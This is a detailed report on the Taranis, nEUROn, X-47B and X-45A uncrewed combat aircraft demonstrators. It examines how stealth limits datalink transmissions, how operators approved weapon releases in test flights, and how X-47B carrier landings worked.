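# Autonomy, operator links and weapon release in the stealth demonstrators Taranis, nEUROn, X-47B and X-45

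## Stealth, radio links and human approval: the four programmes and the terms they used

Taranis, nEUROn, the X-47B and the X-45A are uncrewed jet aircraft that Britain, a French-led group of European states and the United States first flew between 2002 and 2013. All four are demonstrators, built to prove technologies in flight rather than to enter service. They are uncrewed combat aircraft, meaning reusable aircraft that fly with no one on board and are intended to carry weapons. Older sources call them UCAVs, for unmanned combat air vehicles.

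The developers wanted an aircraft that enemy sensors could detect only at short range, and they also said that a person would approve every weapon release. These aims are hard to combine, because a stealthy aircraft is safest when it does not transmit, and a request for approval normally travels by radio.

### The four aircraft

The American line began in March 1998, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, invited companies to design an uncrewed aircraft for the "first day of the war". In *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle Advanced Technology Demonstration* (1998), DARPA and the US Air Force set the mission as suppression of enemy air defences, meaning attacks on radars and surface-to-air missile sites to open the way for other aircraft. Boeing (1999) announced that it had won the second phase, a $131 million cost-shared effort to develop two aircraft,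 the X-45As, and a control station. Boeing also designed the larger X-45B and X-45C, but neither flew under those names.

In 2003 the Pentagon merged the Air Force project with a Navy one, and four years later the Navy chose Northrop Grumman's X-47B over the X-45C for a narrower task. Rutherford (2013) explained in *The Unmanned Combat Air System Demonstrator X-47B* that the Navy wanted to show that an uncrewed aircraft could work from a carrier and had no plans to put the X-47B itself into service.

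France launched nEUROn in 2003. According to Dassault Aviation's *nEUROn*, the governments of Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland joined, along with companies from those countries, and Dassault led the work as prime contractor. Britain's Taranis cost £185 million, which the UK Ministry of Defence and industry funded jointly, according to the ministry's *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft* (2014).

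| Aircraft | Sponsor | Builder | Flown | Purpose | Weapon dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-45A | DARPA and US Air Force, later with the US Navy | Boeing | 2002–2005 | Show that a highly autonomous aircraft could attack air defences | Yes, inert bombs in 2004 |
| X-47B | US Navy, after a DARPA-led start | Northrop Grumman | 2011–2015 | Show that an uncrewed jet could operate from an aircraft carrier | No |
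| nEUROn | France, with Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland | Dassault Aviation and partner companies | From 2012 | Develop and test stealthy attack technology in a European team | Yes, an inert bomb in 2015 |
| Taranis | UK Ministry of Defence and British industry | BAE Systems and partner companies | 2013–2015 | Test stealthy long-range surveillance and attack | No, simulated release only |

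The four aircraft are not equally stealthy. Michael Francis, who directed the merged American programme, told FlightGlobal in 2004 that the X-47B "does not meet all the low-observability goals". Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray* described the aircraft the Navy later required as "LO-relevant", where LO means low observable. The X-47B is therefore less direct evidence than the other three of how a stealthy aircraft communicates with its operator.

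### Why a stealthy aircraft limits its own transmissions

A radar sends out radio energy and detects the small part that bounces back. Engineers express the strength of that echo as a radar cross section, the size of an ideal reflector that would return the same signal. Designers shrink it by angling the aircraft's surfaces to deflect energy away from the radar, adding absorbent materials and carrying weapons inside the body. They also reduce the heat that infrared sensors can detect. An aircraft that combines these measures is called low observable, or "stealthy".

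A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the energy spreads out on the way to the aircraft and again on the way back. Detection range therefore falls only with the fourth root of the radar cross section. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* (1999), a tenfold reduction in cross section cuts the notional detection range by 44 per cent. By the same rule, cutting the range by 90 per cent would take a ten-thousandfold reduction in cross section.

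A shorter detection range leaves the defender less time. The magazine simulated an attack at 25,000 feet on a heavily defended capital city. Missile batteries had valid shots at a conventional aircraft over a span of 29 minutes, and at a stealthy one over a span of eight. The simulation used simplified shapes because real signature data are secret, so the figures illustrate the effect but do not measure any real aircraft. The magazine's publisher is an association that promotes the US Air Force.

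Shaping and coatings do not hide the aircraft's own radio signals. An enemy with a sensitive receiver can listen for them without switching on a radar. Because these signals travel only one way, they weaken with the square of distance, while a radar echo weakens with the fourth power. A strong transmission in all directions can expose an aircraft at ranges where radar would still miss it. The War Zone's *The RQ-180 Drone Will Emerge From The Shadows* compares the effect to tearing the stealth away altogether.

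Antennas are also a problem, because a blade that sticks out of a smooth body reflects radar. AINonline (2016) reported from a talk by BAE Systems engineers that Taranis flew its first trials with protruding blade antennas. The team replaced every antenna with a low-signature type for later trials, according to an official release that DefenceTalk reposted.

Military planners limit or stop an aircraft's own radio, radar and laser transmissions so that these do not reveal it, a practice called emissions control. The U.S. Army's *Adapting to Multi-Domain Battlefield* defines the term more broadly, as the selective and controlled use of emitters, which covers sound as well. DARPA included emissions control in its plans for the X-45 line. Its *System Capability Document*, an appendix to the 1998 invitation, lists as desirable that the aircraft "eliminate, reduce, mask, or diffuse" its electronic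 emissions. DARPA also wrote there that all lethal operations "shall" require prior human authorization. This wording is stronger than the wording on emissions, though DARPA left nearly all of the specifications open to trade-offs.

Receiving a message, by contrast, does not reveal the aircraft. ADBR's *Advanced Data Links* cites the American F-22 fighter, which receives data over Link 16, the standard tactical network of the US and its allies, but does not transmit on it. An operator can likewise send an order to an uncrewed aircraft that does not transmit. But the aircraft has to transmit to send back a picture of the target, request a decision or even confirm that the order arrived.

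At a given distance and with given antennas, each bit needs a minimum amount of energy to arrive intact, so sending ten times as many bits per second takes ten times the power. *Communications Networks to Support Integrated Intelligence, Surveillance, Reconnaissance, and Strike Operations* (Ghashghai, 2004), a RAND study for the US Air Force, concluded that sending large amounts of data can compromise the low observability of fighters and bombers. The study considered only ground-based receivers and the simplest type of detector, so a capable enemy might detect transmissions more easily than it assumed.

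By Ghashghai's figures, existing links vary widely in capacity. The older military network JTIDS carried a few kilobits per second, while the Common Data Link family carried up to 274 megabits per second and fell back to 10 under jamming. A ten-megabit image would take about half an hour to send at five kilobits per second, one second at the fallback rate and a twenty-fifth of a second at full speed. The operator's yes-or-no answer needs very little capacity on any of these links.

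### Kinds of datalink

A datalink is the radio connection that carries commands to the aircraft and images and status data back. Links differ in the signal's path and in how the sender transmits it, and one link can combine several of the features below.

A line-of-sight link runs directly between the aircraft and a ground station, ship or other aircraft. The curve of the Earth limits its range. At 40,000 feet, the ceiling of the X-45A, the radio horizon is about 450 kilometres away. Another aircraft can extend the range by relaying the signal, an option DARPA included in its 1998 plans.

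A satellite link is not limited by the horizon, so an operator can sit on another continent. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reported that satellites grew more important to the US programme as its missions changed. The aircraft points its transmission upward, away from receivers on the ground, but reaching a distant satellite takes power or a large antenna.

A directional link concentrates the signal in a narrow beam, so a listener outside the beam receives only leakage (sidelobes). The F-35 fighter uses such a beam to exchange data with other F-35s. Ghashghai warned that narrowing the main beam can strengthen the sidelobes, and that suppressing them makes the antenna larger. She rated laser beams the most robust option above about 12 kilometres, since clouds absorb them below that height.

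A burst transmission compresses a message into a very short signal, so an enemy receiver has little time to notice it and work out where it came from. But sending the same message in a tenth of the time takes ten times the power during the burst.

Engineers can also spread a signal thinly across many frequencies, which makes it harder to pick out from background noise. ADBR notes that this gives limited protection against advanced listening equipment, and that lowering the power to avoid detection makes the signal easier to jam.

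### Three meanings of autonomy

Press releases and news reports use "autonomous" for flying without a remote pilot, for finding a target without a person and for releasing a weapon without a person. An aircraft that flies without a remote pilot may still need a person to find targets and release weapons.

Flying without a remote pilot means software steers the aircraft along a route, and may choose the route, while the operator supervises. All four demonstrators flew this way. Finding a target without a person means software picks out an object in sensor data and classifies it as something to attack. Releasing a weapon without a person means no one decides on the attack before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

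The British ministry's 2014 announcement credits BAE Systems with the "full autonomy elements" of Taranis and also describes a system that works "under the control of a human operator". The two statements are consistent if "full autonomy" refers to flying and managing the mission, which is the most likely reading, but the ministry did not define the phrase. SpaceDaily (2005) carried a Boeing release with a similar pairing. A company manager praised the X-45A for reacting autonomously while engaging a target, and the accompanying text described the aircraft as "always managed by the pilot-operator". The autonomous part was the flight plan the aircraft made to stay clear of simulated missile sites.

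A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack until that person approves. In BAE Systems' description, Taranis flies to a search area and identifies a target, mission command verifies the target, and the aircraft carries out a simulated firing only on the commander's authority. Release authorization is the commander's decision that a weapon may be released against a given target. Other sources call it consent or approval.

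A person is on the loop when the system can act by itself while that person watches and can stop it. AFCEA reported such an arrangement for the X-45, whose control station let an operator monitor the aircraft and intervene when new information changed the mission. The terms apply to individual functions, so an operator can be on the loop for the route and in the loop for the weapon during the same flight.

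A pre-planned target is one that people select before take-off. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* describes a 2005 test in which two aircraft flew a planned mission against simulated missile sites and then met a pop-up threat, a site that was not in the mission plan. The software worked out which aircraft should attack it, and the operator checked this plan before the attack.

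In its 1998 document, DARPA wanted the aircraft to engage pop-up threats by itself, "given prior consent". Such consent satisfies a rule that a person must authorize lethal force, but it covers targets that nobody has yet seen. "Authorization" in this sense doesn't require a person to judge the particular target, which the Taranis commander was supposed to do.

Lost-link behaviour is what an aircraft is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. DARPA asked for an aircraft that could respond to a lost datalink by itself and would fly home when its remaining options went beyond what people had authorized in advance. This programming matters even when no equipment has failed, because a stealthy aircraft under strict emissions control is deliberately out of contact.

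### What the public sources can support

Most of the public record consists of press releases from companies and governments. These are reliable for dates, partners and whether an event took place, but much less so for performance. The British Ministry of Defence announced that Taranis had surpassed all expectations, and Dassault called the technological results of nEUROn outstanding, but neither published a measured radar signature.

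Engineers' papers and talks give more detail, for example about the antennas on Taranis, although employers normally clear them before release. Trade reporters add admissions that a press office would leave out, such as Francis's remark about the X-47B. Planning documents like DARPA's record what a sponsor wanted before anyone had built the aircraft, so they are poor evidence of what flew. Official test reports can settle narrower points. The museum mentions one inert weapon from the X-45A in 2004, while the US Department of Defense's *Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS)* lists two inert 250-pound bombs, one unguided and one with satellite guidance.

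A minister who promises that a person will approve each attack commits the government to a policy that Parliament or the press can hold it to. The promise does not show how the software works or what the aircraft would do without a radio link.

Much of what an outsider would need to check these claims is secret. DARPA classified the 1998 appendix that described the missions and supplied further guidance on survivability separately. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the agency barred foreign companies from the competition because the designs would probably use specially protected technology. The British ministry gave very few scientists and engineers full access to Taranis.

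The Defense Science Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles and Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2004) notes that its panel, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, had no access to current secret programmes on making uncrewed aircraft harder to shoot down. The members relied on what they had learned from similar programmes over the previous 10 to 15 years.

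## X-45A: a ground operator consents to each attack, 2002 to 2005

Public accounts of individual X-45A flights are detailed enough to distinguish the software's decisions from the operator's. Wherever DARPA, the Air Force or Boeing described the approval of an attack, a person on the ground gave it. The flights did not test whether the aircraft could request that consent undetected, because they took place over California test ranges where no enemy was listening, and the aircraft was built without the treatments that make a stealthy shape hard to detect.

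### One operator, several aircraft

DARPA and the Air Force wanted to remove the pilot from the aircraft but keep the pilot's judgement. *X-45 Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle (UCAV)*, a Federation of American Scientists page that reproduces the programme's aims, describes controllers who decide, within the rules of engagement, whether the aircraft uses force. The same passage describes the aircraft attacking several targets in one mission "under minimal human supervision". The two aims are compatible if software flies the aircraft and the operator steps in for decisions about force.

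*Defense Acquisitions* (2003), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the original requirements. The aircraft had to fly itself from take-off to landing, and one control station had to handle one or several aircraft over a secure network. The requirements also included "human involvement" in targeting, weapons delivery and damage assessment. GAO did not define "involvement", which is looser than the prior authorization that DARPA had demanded in 1998.

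Estimates of how many aircraft one person could supervise varied. Before the first flight, Lewis reported in Flight International that one operator would control up to four. The Predator, a slower drone that the Air Force already flew, needed two people per aircraft. Tirpak (2002), in *Heavyweight Contender*, put the number at three to five and added that the operator would have no joystick and probably would not be a pilot. According to *UAV Avionics* (Adams, 2005), one operator had by then controlled two aircraft in flight, four routinely in simulation and six in the laboratory. A person supervising four aircraft cannot follow each one closely, so consent would probably mean checking a target that the software had already found.

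### The planned attack, step by step

Lewis set out the sequence that DARPA planned to demonstrate:

1. The aircraft detects the signals of a radar on the ground.
2. It manoeuvres to take a picture of the site with synthetic-aperture radar, which combines echoes collected along the flight path into one detailed image.
3. It sends the picture to mission control.
4. Mission control authorizes the attack.
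5. The aircraft attacks.

The trials would use a simulated radar picture, and at the end of this block of testing a single armed X-45 would attack a mock radar site.

The aircraft can detect the enemy radar and receive the authorization without transmitting. It has to transmit to take the picture, again to send it, and once more if the operator wants to see the damage afterwards. An attack with consent therefore exposes the aircraft at least twice in the minutes before it releases the weapon, unless the picture comes from another source.

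Richard Alldredge, Boeing's programme manager, told Lewis that dropping a weapon was "just icing on the cake". He cared more about everything that had to happen before a person could approve the release. Lewis added that this depended on reliable, real-time data exchange between the aircraft and the ground station, including the target's identity and location.

The tactics left little time for such an exchange. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Send in the UCAVs* (2001), General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, described decoys that would fly into enemy territory and provoke radar crews into switching on. The uncrewed aircraft would wait overhead and attack each radar as soon as it began to transmit. GAO noted that mobile missile sites give an attacker less time than fixed ones. When the Pentagon brought the schedule forward, it dropped the requirement for the first operational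 version to attack mobile sites reactively.

### Lost contact, and a "political decision"

Lewis wrote that the demonstration would help determine how to divide the work between software and operator. But the Air Force Research Laboratory, which gave the programme technical support, told him that how much autonomy to allow would ultimately be a "political decision". The Pentagon did not issue a directive on autonomy in weapons until 2012.

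Dave Lanham, who led the laboratory's work on uncrewed aircraft, expected a person to remain in the loop for identifying targets and authorizing weapon release. His "rule number one" was that the aircraft must have a planned response if it lost contact. The options he gave were to loiter until the link came back, continue the mission, or return to base.

Loitering keeps the decision with the operator, but the aircraft may have to circle within reach of the missiles it came to attack. Returning to base gives up the attack. Continuing matters most for human control, because the rest of the mission may include an attack. Lanham did not say whether an aircraft that continued could release a weapon, or who would choose among the options. Under DARPA's 1998 rule on lost links, the aircraft could carry on to a target that someone had already approved but could not attack a new one.

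Officials disagreed about how long the Air Force would need a person to consent to weapon release. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported an assumption that this consent would be needed "at least until" the aircraft had a record of finding the right targets. George Muellner, president of Boeing's Phantom Works, which built the X-45, told the magazine that an operator would confirm that each target was legitimate and approve the release. He thought the aircraft would probably be trusted to do this themselves fairly soon, because their software would learn to recognise individual radars. Daniel Leaf, who headed operational requirements for the Air Force, replied that such confidence would take quite some time.

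The programme office also left open the possibility of relaxing the consent requirement. Its deputy manager, Lieutenant Colonel Roger Thrasher, said in AFCEA's *Combat-Survivable Unmanned Aircraft Take Flight* that a human is always in command of the vehicle, but that as confidence grew, the aircraft could move toward operating by itself within a set of rules of engagement. His assurance that the operator would know what he was aiming at applied "at the outset". These officials treated consent as a condition for the first generation, and only Leaf spoke of a long delay before anyone relaxed it.

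The word "autonomous" is easy to misunderstand in Tirpak's 2002 article. Tirpak writes that a later version, Block 20, would orbit the battlefield, detect new air defence threats and "autonomously attack them". In the same article, an operator consents to weapon release while the aircraft does everything else, from take-off to landing. The two passages are consistent if "attack" means choosing an aircraft, planning the approach and flying it.

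Tirpak listed target identification among the aircraft's jobs, whereas Lanham had expected a person to do it. If software identifies the target, an operator who consents to the attack depends on that identification being right, unless he also receives a picture good enough to check it.

### First flights and the two bomb drops

The X-45A first flew on 22 May 2002. *A Drone Named Elsie May Becomes a Museum Artifact* (Tedeschi, 2024) reports that the flight lasted 14 minutes and reached 225 miles per hour. Basic tests ended in February 2003 after 16 flights and nearly 13 hours in the air, according to the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle (UCAV)*. The team then tested the next block of software for three weeks on a T-33, an older crewed jet, before loading it on the X-45As.

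GAO judged at that point that the difficult work was still ahead. The programme had completed 55 of 160 planned demonstrations and had not begun those against mobile targets. The Air Force and DARPA rated the chance of a working targeting and engagement process in the first operational aircraft at under 30 per cent, and the chance of secure and robust communications at between 30 and 70 per cent.

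The table shows how software and operator shared the work in the flights that included a weapon release or a simulated attack.

| Flight | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2004, unguided bomb | Flew a rehearsed plan and carried out the release | Directed the release |
| 18 April 2004, guided bomb | Flew the attack, opened the bay and released the bomb once in range | Confirmed the target, armed the weapon and cleared the release |
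| 4 February 2005, two aircraft, simulated weapons | Chose which aircraft should attack | Consented to the attack |
| 52nd flight, 2005, simulated weapons | Planned a new route around simulated missile sites | Managed the aircraft throughout |
| 10 August 2005, two aircraft, simulated weapons | Chose the route, evaded a new threat and chose which aircraft should attack | Approved the route, then authorized the attack |

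Official pages conflict over which of the two bombs hit a target. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*, the bomb dropped on 20 March landed within inches of a truck on the range at Edwards Air Force Base. But DARPA's *J-UCAS Makes History, Drops Inert Bomb* (2004), issued four days after the flight, calls the drop a weapons separation test, which checks that the bomb falls cleanly away from the aircraft. It describes the bomb as unguided and mentions no target. Davis's Air Force report on the same flight, *X-45A successfully releases inert weapon*, also describes an unguided bomb and mentions no hit.

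The X-45A hit its target on 18 April. DARPA's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) reports that a satellite-guided 250-pound bomb landed within a few feet of the target at the Navy's China Lake range. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force also dates the hit to April. An unguided bomb falling more than ten kilometres would rarely land within inches of a truck, and the Flight Test Center's page places the April drop at Edwards, so the page probably mixes up the two flights.

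The March flight mainly tested the link. Davis reported that the aircraft tried sending a radar image to the operator within limits on time and bandwidth, but he gave neither the limits nor the size of the image. The time matters because links differ widely in speed, according to Ghashghai's figures. The image was probably simulated, since Adams wrote that only the later X-45C would have real sensors. If so, the flight tested the exchange between aircraft and operator but not the use of an onboard radar to find a target.

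The operator gave three commands during the April flight: target confirmation, arm and cleared to release. The aircraft then determined on its own when it was within range and released the bomb. DARPA described the manoeuvres, the operation of the bay doors and the release sequence as autonomous "under human operator supervision".

The operator authorized the attack before the software judged that the aircraft was in range, so the software chose the moment of release. This order matters for stealth because an aircraft built this way could in principle receive its clearance early and then stop using the radio until it had released the bomb. DARPA did not report how much time passed between clearance and release, or whether the operator could still call off the attack during that time.

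### Control passes between stations

The programme next tested one operator with two aircraft. Boeing (2004) announced that both X-45As flew under the control of a single pilot-operator on 1 August 2004. The aircraft adjusted their own positions to hold preset formations, and neither made an attack.

The Air Force then passed control of the aircraft between ground stations. Davis reported in *‘Line of Sight’ test brings out tactical side of X-45A* that on 9 December 2004 a pilot at Edwards handed it to a colleague at Boeing's site in Seattle, nearly 900 miles away. The Seattle pilot sent four commands to change speed and altitude, which the aircraft carried out, and then returned control. Adams noted that the handover went through a satellite.

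On 27 January 2005 the team tried a handover over a direct radio link. The main pilot passed control of both aircraft to a second pilot, who stood in for an operator near the fighting but sat only 100 feet from the main station. The second pilot directed one aircraft to capture radar images, then gave control back.

These flights showed that the person who consents does not have to stay in one place or at one station. They also showed how much the programme relied on two-way contact, because a pilot in Seattle could not know whether the aircraft had carried out a command unless it reported its position and condition back.

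### Simulated attacks in 2005

On 4 February 2005 two X-45As flew a simulated combat mission that testers called Peacekeeper. Aviation Week's *Boeing X-45A makes 50th flight with simulated combat mission* gives their altitudes as 24,500 and 25,500 feet. According to the Flight Test Center, the aircraft entered a patrol pattern and then received an alert about a target. The software compared their positions, fuel and notional weapons to decide which should attack. That aircraft changed course, and the pilot on the ground consented to the attack. Another simulated threat then appeared in disguise, and the other X-45A destroyed it. The Center mentions consent only for the first attack.

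A later account, the Air Force Flight Test Center's *Boeing X-45A UCAVs Flew Simulated Combat Missions* (2021), goes further and credits the aircraft with identifying both threats on their own. This overstates the achievement. If the sensors were simulated, as Adams wrote, the aircraft reacted to signals that the testers had supplied. The mission was good evidence that software could divide targets between two aircraft, but not that it could tell a missile site from something else.

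The 52nd flight, with a single aircraft at 29,000 feet, tested how the X-45A responded to threats. Testers switched on several simulated missile radars, and the aircraft drew up a new flight plan to stay out of their range. It then attacked its simulated priority target and assessed the simulated damage. Boeing did not describe a separate approval for the attack, so the flight is better evidence of route planning than of operator consent.

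Boeing (2005) gave the fullest account of shared control when it announced the final missions, flights 63 and 64, on 10 August 2005. The two aircraft took off and used onboard software to work out the best route through an area of 30 by 60 miles. The pilot approved the route before they entered the area. Their task was to destroy radars and missile launchers that planners had identified beforehand.

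During the flight a simulated pop-up site appeared. The two aircraft evaded it and determined which of them had the best position, weapons and fuel to attack the higher-priority target. Boeing did not say whether this target was the new site, although the Air Force museum describes it that way. The pilot authorized the attack, and the aircraft simulated a weapon drop. They then engaged another simulated target before returning to base.

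By this point the operator made two decisions in a mission. He approved a route before the aircraft entered the defended area, and he approved an attack after the aircraft proposed one. The software handled everything between those decisions, including which aircraft would attack. The approvals were a setting, so the same aircraft could have worked with fewer of them.

### Permission or veto

Adams reported that the pilot could set the X-45A's level of autonomy, from a setting where the aircraft asked for permission at every step to one where it carried out an action unless the pilot intervened within a certain time. In this report's terms, the pilot could move from being in the loop to being on the loop without any change to the aircraft.

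The difference between requiring a pilot's consent and allowing a veto matters most when the aircraft receives no reply. An aircraft that needs consent does nothing, whereas one that waits for a veto goes ahead, even if the pilot sent a veto that did not get through. Emissions control would make the problem worse, since the pilot may not know what the aircraft has proposed.

Adams did not say whether the timed setting could apply to weapon release. She wrote that aircraft in the wider programme would be able to operate independently "short of pulling the trigger", which suggests that it would not. The accounts of the flights also describe the operator giving consent, and none describes a release by default. The evidence that a person controlled each release is therefore good for the flights that the programme publicised, but weaker for what the design would have allowed in war.

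### A stealthy outline without the treatment

The Air Force called the X-45A stealthy, and Tedeschi introduces it as a "stealth aircraft". In March 2004 DARPA described it more exactly as an aircraft "with a stealthy shape". According to Lewis, the first two aircraft kept the outer lines of a stealthy vehicle but had metal structures and no low-observable treatment. The programme planned to add such features to a third aircraft.

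That aircraft became the X-45B, which Boeing never flew. GAO described it as incorporating low-observable technology, and AFCEA's article reported treatments to reduce its signature. The two X-45As, the only aircraft in the line that flew, therefore had the least need to limit their own transmissions, because radar could probably have detected them anyway.

The X-45A used ordinary military radios. Adams listed a Rockwell Collins ARC-210 and a BAE Systems Link 16 terminal. According to Northrop Grumman, aircraft of the joint programme that followed would also have needed a wideband satellite link.

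Boeing counted 64 flights in all, and the published accounts of them include no mission under strict emissions control. Such a test may have happened, since Tedeschi notes that much of the programme's documentation remains classified. But the publicly known trials do not show that the X-45A could stay stealthy while an operator consented to each attack.

### The joint programme and its common operating system

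In December 2002 the Pentagon told the Air Force and the Navy to manage their uncrewed combat aircraft together. The joint office, led by DARPA, opened in October 2003, and the programme was named Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS). FlightGlobal described it as a $4 billion programme. Boeing had to drop the X-45B and build at least three larger X-45Cs, while Northrop Grumman would build at least two X-47Bs, the aircraft that later flew carrier trials without weapons.

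The X-45C was larger than the aircraft at Edwards. Boeing gave its length as 39 feet and its wingspan as 49. It would carry 4,500 pounds of weapons and strike more than 1,200 nautical miles from base. Adams added that it would have a passive receiver to detect enemy radars and could carry a real synthetic-aperture radar. The receiver emits no signal that could reveal the aircraft. Several aircraft could locate an emitter together by combining measurements from different positions, but they would have to communicate with each other to do so.

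Pitarys, DARPA's deputy director for common systems, said in a 2004 conference speech that the common operating system was software to connect aircraft, control stations, sensors, weapons and radio links. Despite its name, it would not run a computer as Windows does. Michael Francis, who directed the programme, told FlightGlobal that the system included anything beyond the individual aircraft.

The system would manage every communications link, from military satellites to Link 16 and secret ground networks, dividing bandwidth among users and maintaining quality of service. To support command, it would give operators a shared picture of the battle and decision aids. Contingency management would handle failures so that the aircraft could finish the mission or return home.

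Pitarys said the common operating system was also needed to manage the balance between autonomy and human control, and that the right balance at any moment depended on the mission. The same software would thus have decided both how the aircraft used its radios and how much of the work went to a person. A designer would have to settle the conflict between radio silence and an operator's consent in that software. In FlightGlobal's account, neither Pitarys nor Francis named emissions control among its functions.

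Rick Ludwig, who worked on the X-47 at Northrop Grumman, suggested to Adams that if information from the network was precise enough, an aircraft might be able to release a weapon without finding the target with its own sensors. An operator could then judge the target from pictures from another source, and the aircraft would only need to receive data, not send it. The X-45A flights did not test this idea.

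Francis wanted aircraft that never gave the enemy the same look twice, and he asked what it would mean for testers if the software did not give the same answer twice in a row. An operator who had to approve the software's proposals would face the same difficulty, since he could not learn in training exactly what the aircraft would suggest.

DARPA had two competitors, Boeing and Northrop Grumman, each write parts of the system, with the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University as a neutral referee. The plan had three stages: the basic infrastructure, software for one aircraft, and software for several, the last of which was to run until 2009. By September 2005 Boeing had delivered parts of the infrastructure, and Northrop Grumman was waiting for a contract for the next stage.

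### The end in 2006

Congress cut the Air Force's 2005 funding for the programme by almost half, according to follow-up notes to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*. The Pentagon moved the remaining money from DARPA to the Air Force in December 2004 and ended the programme in 2006.

The decision came out of the Quadrennial Defense Review, the Pentagon's regular review of its forces. *Unmanned Combat Air Systems* (Weatherington, 2006) quotes the review's instruction to restructure the joint programme and develop a longer-range uncrewed aircraft for carriers. According to a budget document, the Department of Defense moved $1,830.5 million to a Navy account for 2007 to 2011.

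Air Force Secretary Michael Wynne said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We’ll Meet Again, J-UCAS* that if the Navy's aircraft worked, the Air Force "could show back up on their doorstep" and buy some.

The published reasons for the decision concern cost and the Navy's need for a carrier aircraft. GAO recorded a worry that J-UCAS aircraft might become too expensive to risk in dangerous airspace, although flying there was the job that had justified them. Nobody in these accounts blamed operator consent or the radio links. The Air Force retired both X-45As to museums, and neither the X-45C nor the finished common operating system flew.

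## X-47B: autonomous carrier flight without weapons

The X-47B outlived the joint programme that the Pentagon ended in 2006 because the Navy still wanted an uncrewed jet for its carriers. The Navy did not use it to repeat the X-45A's bomb drops or simulated attacks. In *Northrop-Grumman selected for Navy UCAS demo*, the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which develops and tests the Navy's aircraft, said the 2007 contract covered catapult take-offs, arrested landings and flight close to a carrier, and that the "air vehicle will not carry weapons." The trials are therefore good evidence of how people and software shared the flying, but weak evidence of how they would share an attack.

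### Mouse clicks instead of a control stick

The X-47B first flew on 4 February 2011 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. UPI (2011) reported that the Navy and Northrop Grumman operated it from a ground control station and wanted to bring an "autonomous" aircraft to carriers.

Crews fly the Predator and Reaper, both American armed drones, remotely with a control stick. The X-47B's operator used a keyboard and mouse, according to Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* (2013). He picked a point on the map, and the onboard computer flew the aircraft there, including banking onto the new course. An aircraft like this is not "remotely piloted", because nobody on the ground moves its controls, but a person still chooses where it goes.

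A pilot with a control stick needs a steady stream of video from the aircraft and has to send commands constantly. An operator who clicks on a map sends only an occasional short message, and the aircraft can keep flying if the datalink drops. Software that flies the aircraft therefore removes one of the main reasons to transmit, but the aircraft still has to send a picture to a person who must approve an attack.

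Accounts of how much the software decided differ in tone. In the Los Angeles Times article *New drone has no pilot anywhere, so who's accountable?* (2012), Carl Johnson, Northrop Grumman's programme manager, said the aircraft would know which weapons it carried and whether a threat was near, and would "do its own math and decide what it should do next". Popular Science stressed that the aircraft generated no orders of its own and chose only among responses that people had programmed. Johnson's description suits a future armed aircraft better than the demonstrator, which carried no weapons.

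### A carrier landing, step by step

The Navy first tested the landing system on a crewed aircraft. On 2 July 2011 an F/A-18 fighter carrying the X-47B's software landed on the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower. Popular Science's *I Am Warplane* reports 36 approaches, 16 touch-and-go landings and six arrested landings, in which a hook under the aircraft catches a cable stretched across the deck. A pilot sat in the cockpit but never touched the stick.

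Smithsonian magazine's *X-47 on Deck, Kind Of* (2011) described this pilot as "in the loop", a phrase it attributed to the Navy. It referred to his job of taking over if the software failed, not to approving an attack. NAVAIR described the same fighter as "remotely controlled all the way to touch down". The two descriptions show that people used these terms loosely even within one programme.

A landing by the X-47B itself went as follows:

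1. The aircraft contacts the ship's air-traffic controllers over the datalink and requests clearance. It sends its altitude and fuel level as data, where a pilot would report them by voice.
2. The ship sends its position, speed and pitch to the aircraft 100 times a second, and the aircraft adjusts its path to match.
3. Three navigation computers on the aircraft compare their results throughout the approach. If one of them disagrees with the others, the software can break off the landing.
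4. The landing signal officer, who judges each approach from the deck, grants or refuses final clearance with a handheld device that sailors call the "pickle".
5. The aircraft touches down and its hook catches a cable.

The second step uses relative GPS. The ship and the aircraft each measure their position from the same satellites, and most errors affect both measurements equally, so the difference between the two positions is much more accurate than either position alone. At its landing speed of about 145 knots, the aircraft moves less than a metre between updates. Researchers predicted that it would touch down within a few feet of the intended point even on a heaving deck.

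Engineers also had to replace the spoken orders that a pilot follows. Popular Science reports that they reduced a carrier operations manual of more than 100 pages to 53 commands. The air boss, the officer who runs flight operations from the ship's tower, could send any of these commands to the aircraft from a screen. A separate mission operator aboard the ship directed the aircraft.

If the landing signal officer waved the X-47B off, or the datalink failed during the approach, the aircraft would fly past the ship and circle round to try again. If contact did not return, it would look for a runway on land and, as a last resort, ditch in the sea. The X-47B therefore would not land without contact with the ship, much as a weapon that needs an operator's consent does not attack without it. The rule worked for landings because the aircraft could safely go elsewhere.

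All of this depends on frequent transmissions in both directions. That is a minor drawback beside a friendly ship in peacetime, but in a war the carrier's crew might also want to hide its signals. The published accounts of the trials describe no landing with a reduced link. According to Popular Science, the programme did not set out to demonstrate protection against hackers. The Navy tested the links against strong electromagnetic fields, and Rutherford reports that the command and control links proved "effectively protected".

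### The trials at sea, 2012 to 2015

The Navy first put the X-47B on a carrier, USS Harry S. Truman, in December 2012 to practise moving it around the deck. The aircraft could not detect the hand signals that sailors use to direct pilots, so a deck controller watched the signals and steered it with a wireless handheld unit. On 14 May 2013 the X-47B made its first catapult launch at sea, from USS George H.W. Bush.

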